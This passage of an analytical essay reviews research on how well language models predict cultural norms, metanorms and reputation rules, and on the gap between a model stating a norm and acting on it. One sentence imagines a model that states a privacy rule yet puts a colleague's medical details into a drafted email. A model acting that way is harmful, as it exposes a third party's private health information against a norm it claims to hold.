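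A model's good score for one population is weak evidence that it will do well for others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models make societies look more alike than they are and get some of the differences wrong. Suppose people in one country rate an act at 3 out of 10 and people in another rate it at 7, while a model predicts 4.5 and 5.5. The model ranks the countries correctly and misses each rating by only 1.5 points, but it predicts a difference of 1 point instead of 4. A traveller who relied on it might not expect the disapproval an act would meet abroad. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, whose 2026 work the study cites, suggest that asking in the local language does not necessarily overcome a model's cultural defaults.

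The models also predict less well where norms differ most from habits. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tests models on *metanorms*, norms about how to respond when somebody breaks a norm. It distinguishes descriptive metanorms (how people do respond) from injunctive ones (how they think people should respond). The scores are averages of F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

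| Who responds to the breach | How people respond | How people should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody close | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| An acquaintance | 0.56 | 0.46 |

For strangers, the models' predictions were less consistent still. *Beyond Right and Wrong* concludes that models are better at extracting regularities from text than at representing the expectations that give those regularities their force. This would support Demski, who expected this of a system that learns from what is common.

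The gap in the scores is modest, though, and F1 also depends on how often the correct answer is "yes". A model that detects 70% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others scores 0.74 if half the cases are real and 0.61 if a quarter are. So if people approve of fewer responses than they make, a model could score lower on approval without being any worse at recognising it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* also notes that two models with similar scores may apply very different social policies. For example, a model with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64, as does one with the two figures reversed, but the first predicts too few objections and the second too many.

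These comparisons don't quite test Demski's contrast. The models had already been trained on ratings and instructions, so their success can't show what imitation achieves by itself. A fairer test would give the same scenarios to a model before and after that later training. If the earlier version predicted people's approval equally well, the information would have come from the text.

### Knowing a rule and following it

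A model that predicts a community's verdicts may give different verdicts itself. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) put 43,200 prompts to a range of models. In each, one person helped or refused to help another, and the model had to say whether the first person's reputation should now be good or bad. The models disagreed about people who dealt with somebody already in bad standing. Researchers on cooperation distinguish several rules for such cases:

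| Rule | Helps somebody in bad standing | Refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Earlier models tended to judge a person mainly by what the person did, as in image scoring. More recent versions accepted any treatment of somebody in bad standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Llama 2 7B's judgements hardly depended on the recipient's reputation. All of these models were trained on large collections of human writing, so the writing alone did not determine which rule a model applied.

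The differences would matter if people relied on such verdicts. Suppose every member of a group tries to help a randomly chosen partner in each round but fails 1% of the time by accident. Under image scoring, 99% are in good standing after any round. Under shunning, a member also loses good standing for meeting a partner in bad standing, so the share in good standing falls by 1% each round and reaches about 37% after 100 rounds. A judge that applied this rule would then rate most members as bad, even though they had nearly always helped.

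A model *represents* a norm if something in it distinguishes acts that comply from acts that don't, for example by giving ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities. It *states* the norm if it can give the rule or the verdict when asked. It *acts on* the norm if its own behaviour complies. Native speakers represent far more grammar than they can state. A model might state that nobody should pass on a colleague's medical details, then include them when a user asks it to draft an email explaining a missed deadline. The studies of appropriateness, metanorms and reputation all tested predictions or verdicts, so a high score in them is weak evidence about what a model would put in that email.

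*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared whether models recognise an error with whether they act on it, by inserting the same errors into users' messages and into the models' own answers. The 14 models tested often corrected an error in the user's message but left the identical error in their own answer. Tsui's measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

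The models can't have learned what was wrong from a word that carries no information about the error, so they must already have been able to recognise many of the mistakes. Tsui suggests that they didn't correct them unprompted because training examples mostly show finished answers without mistakes and seldom show somebody correcting an error. That would fit the way next-word prediction works, since people usually correct their drafts before anyone else reads them, and the text they publish contains the errors they missed but few of the corrections they made. Demski had pointed to this ability to catch and correct one's own mistakes as a sign that people learn more than common usage, and the models had part of it but needed a prompt to use it.
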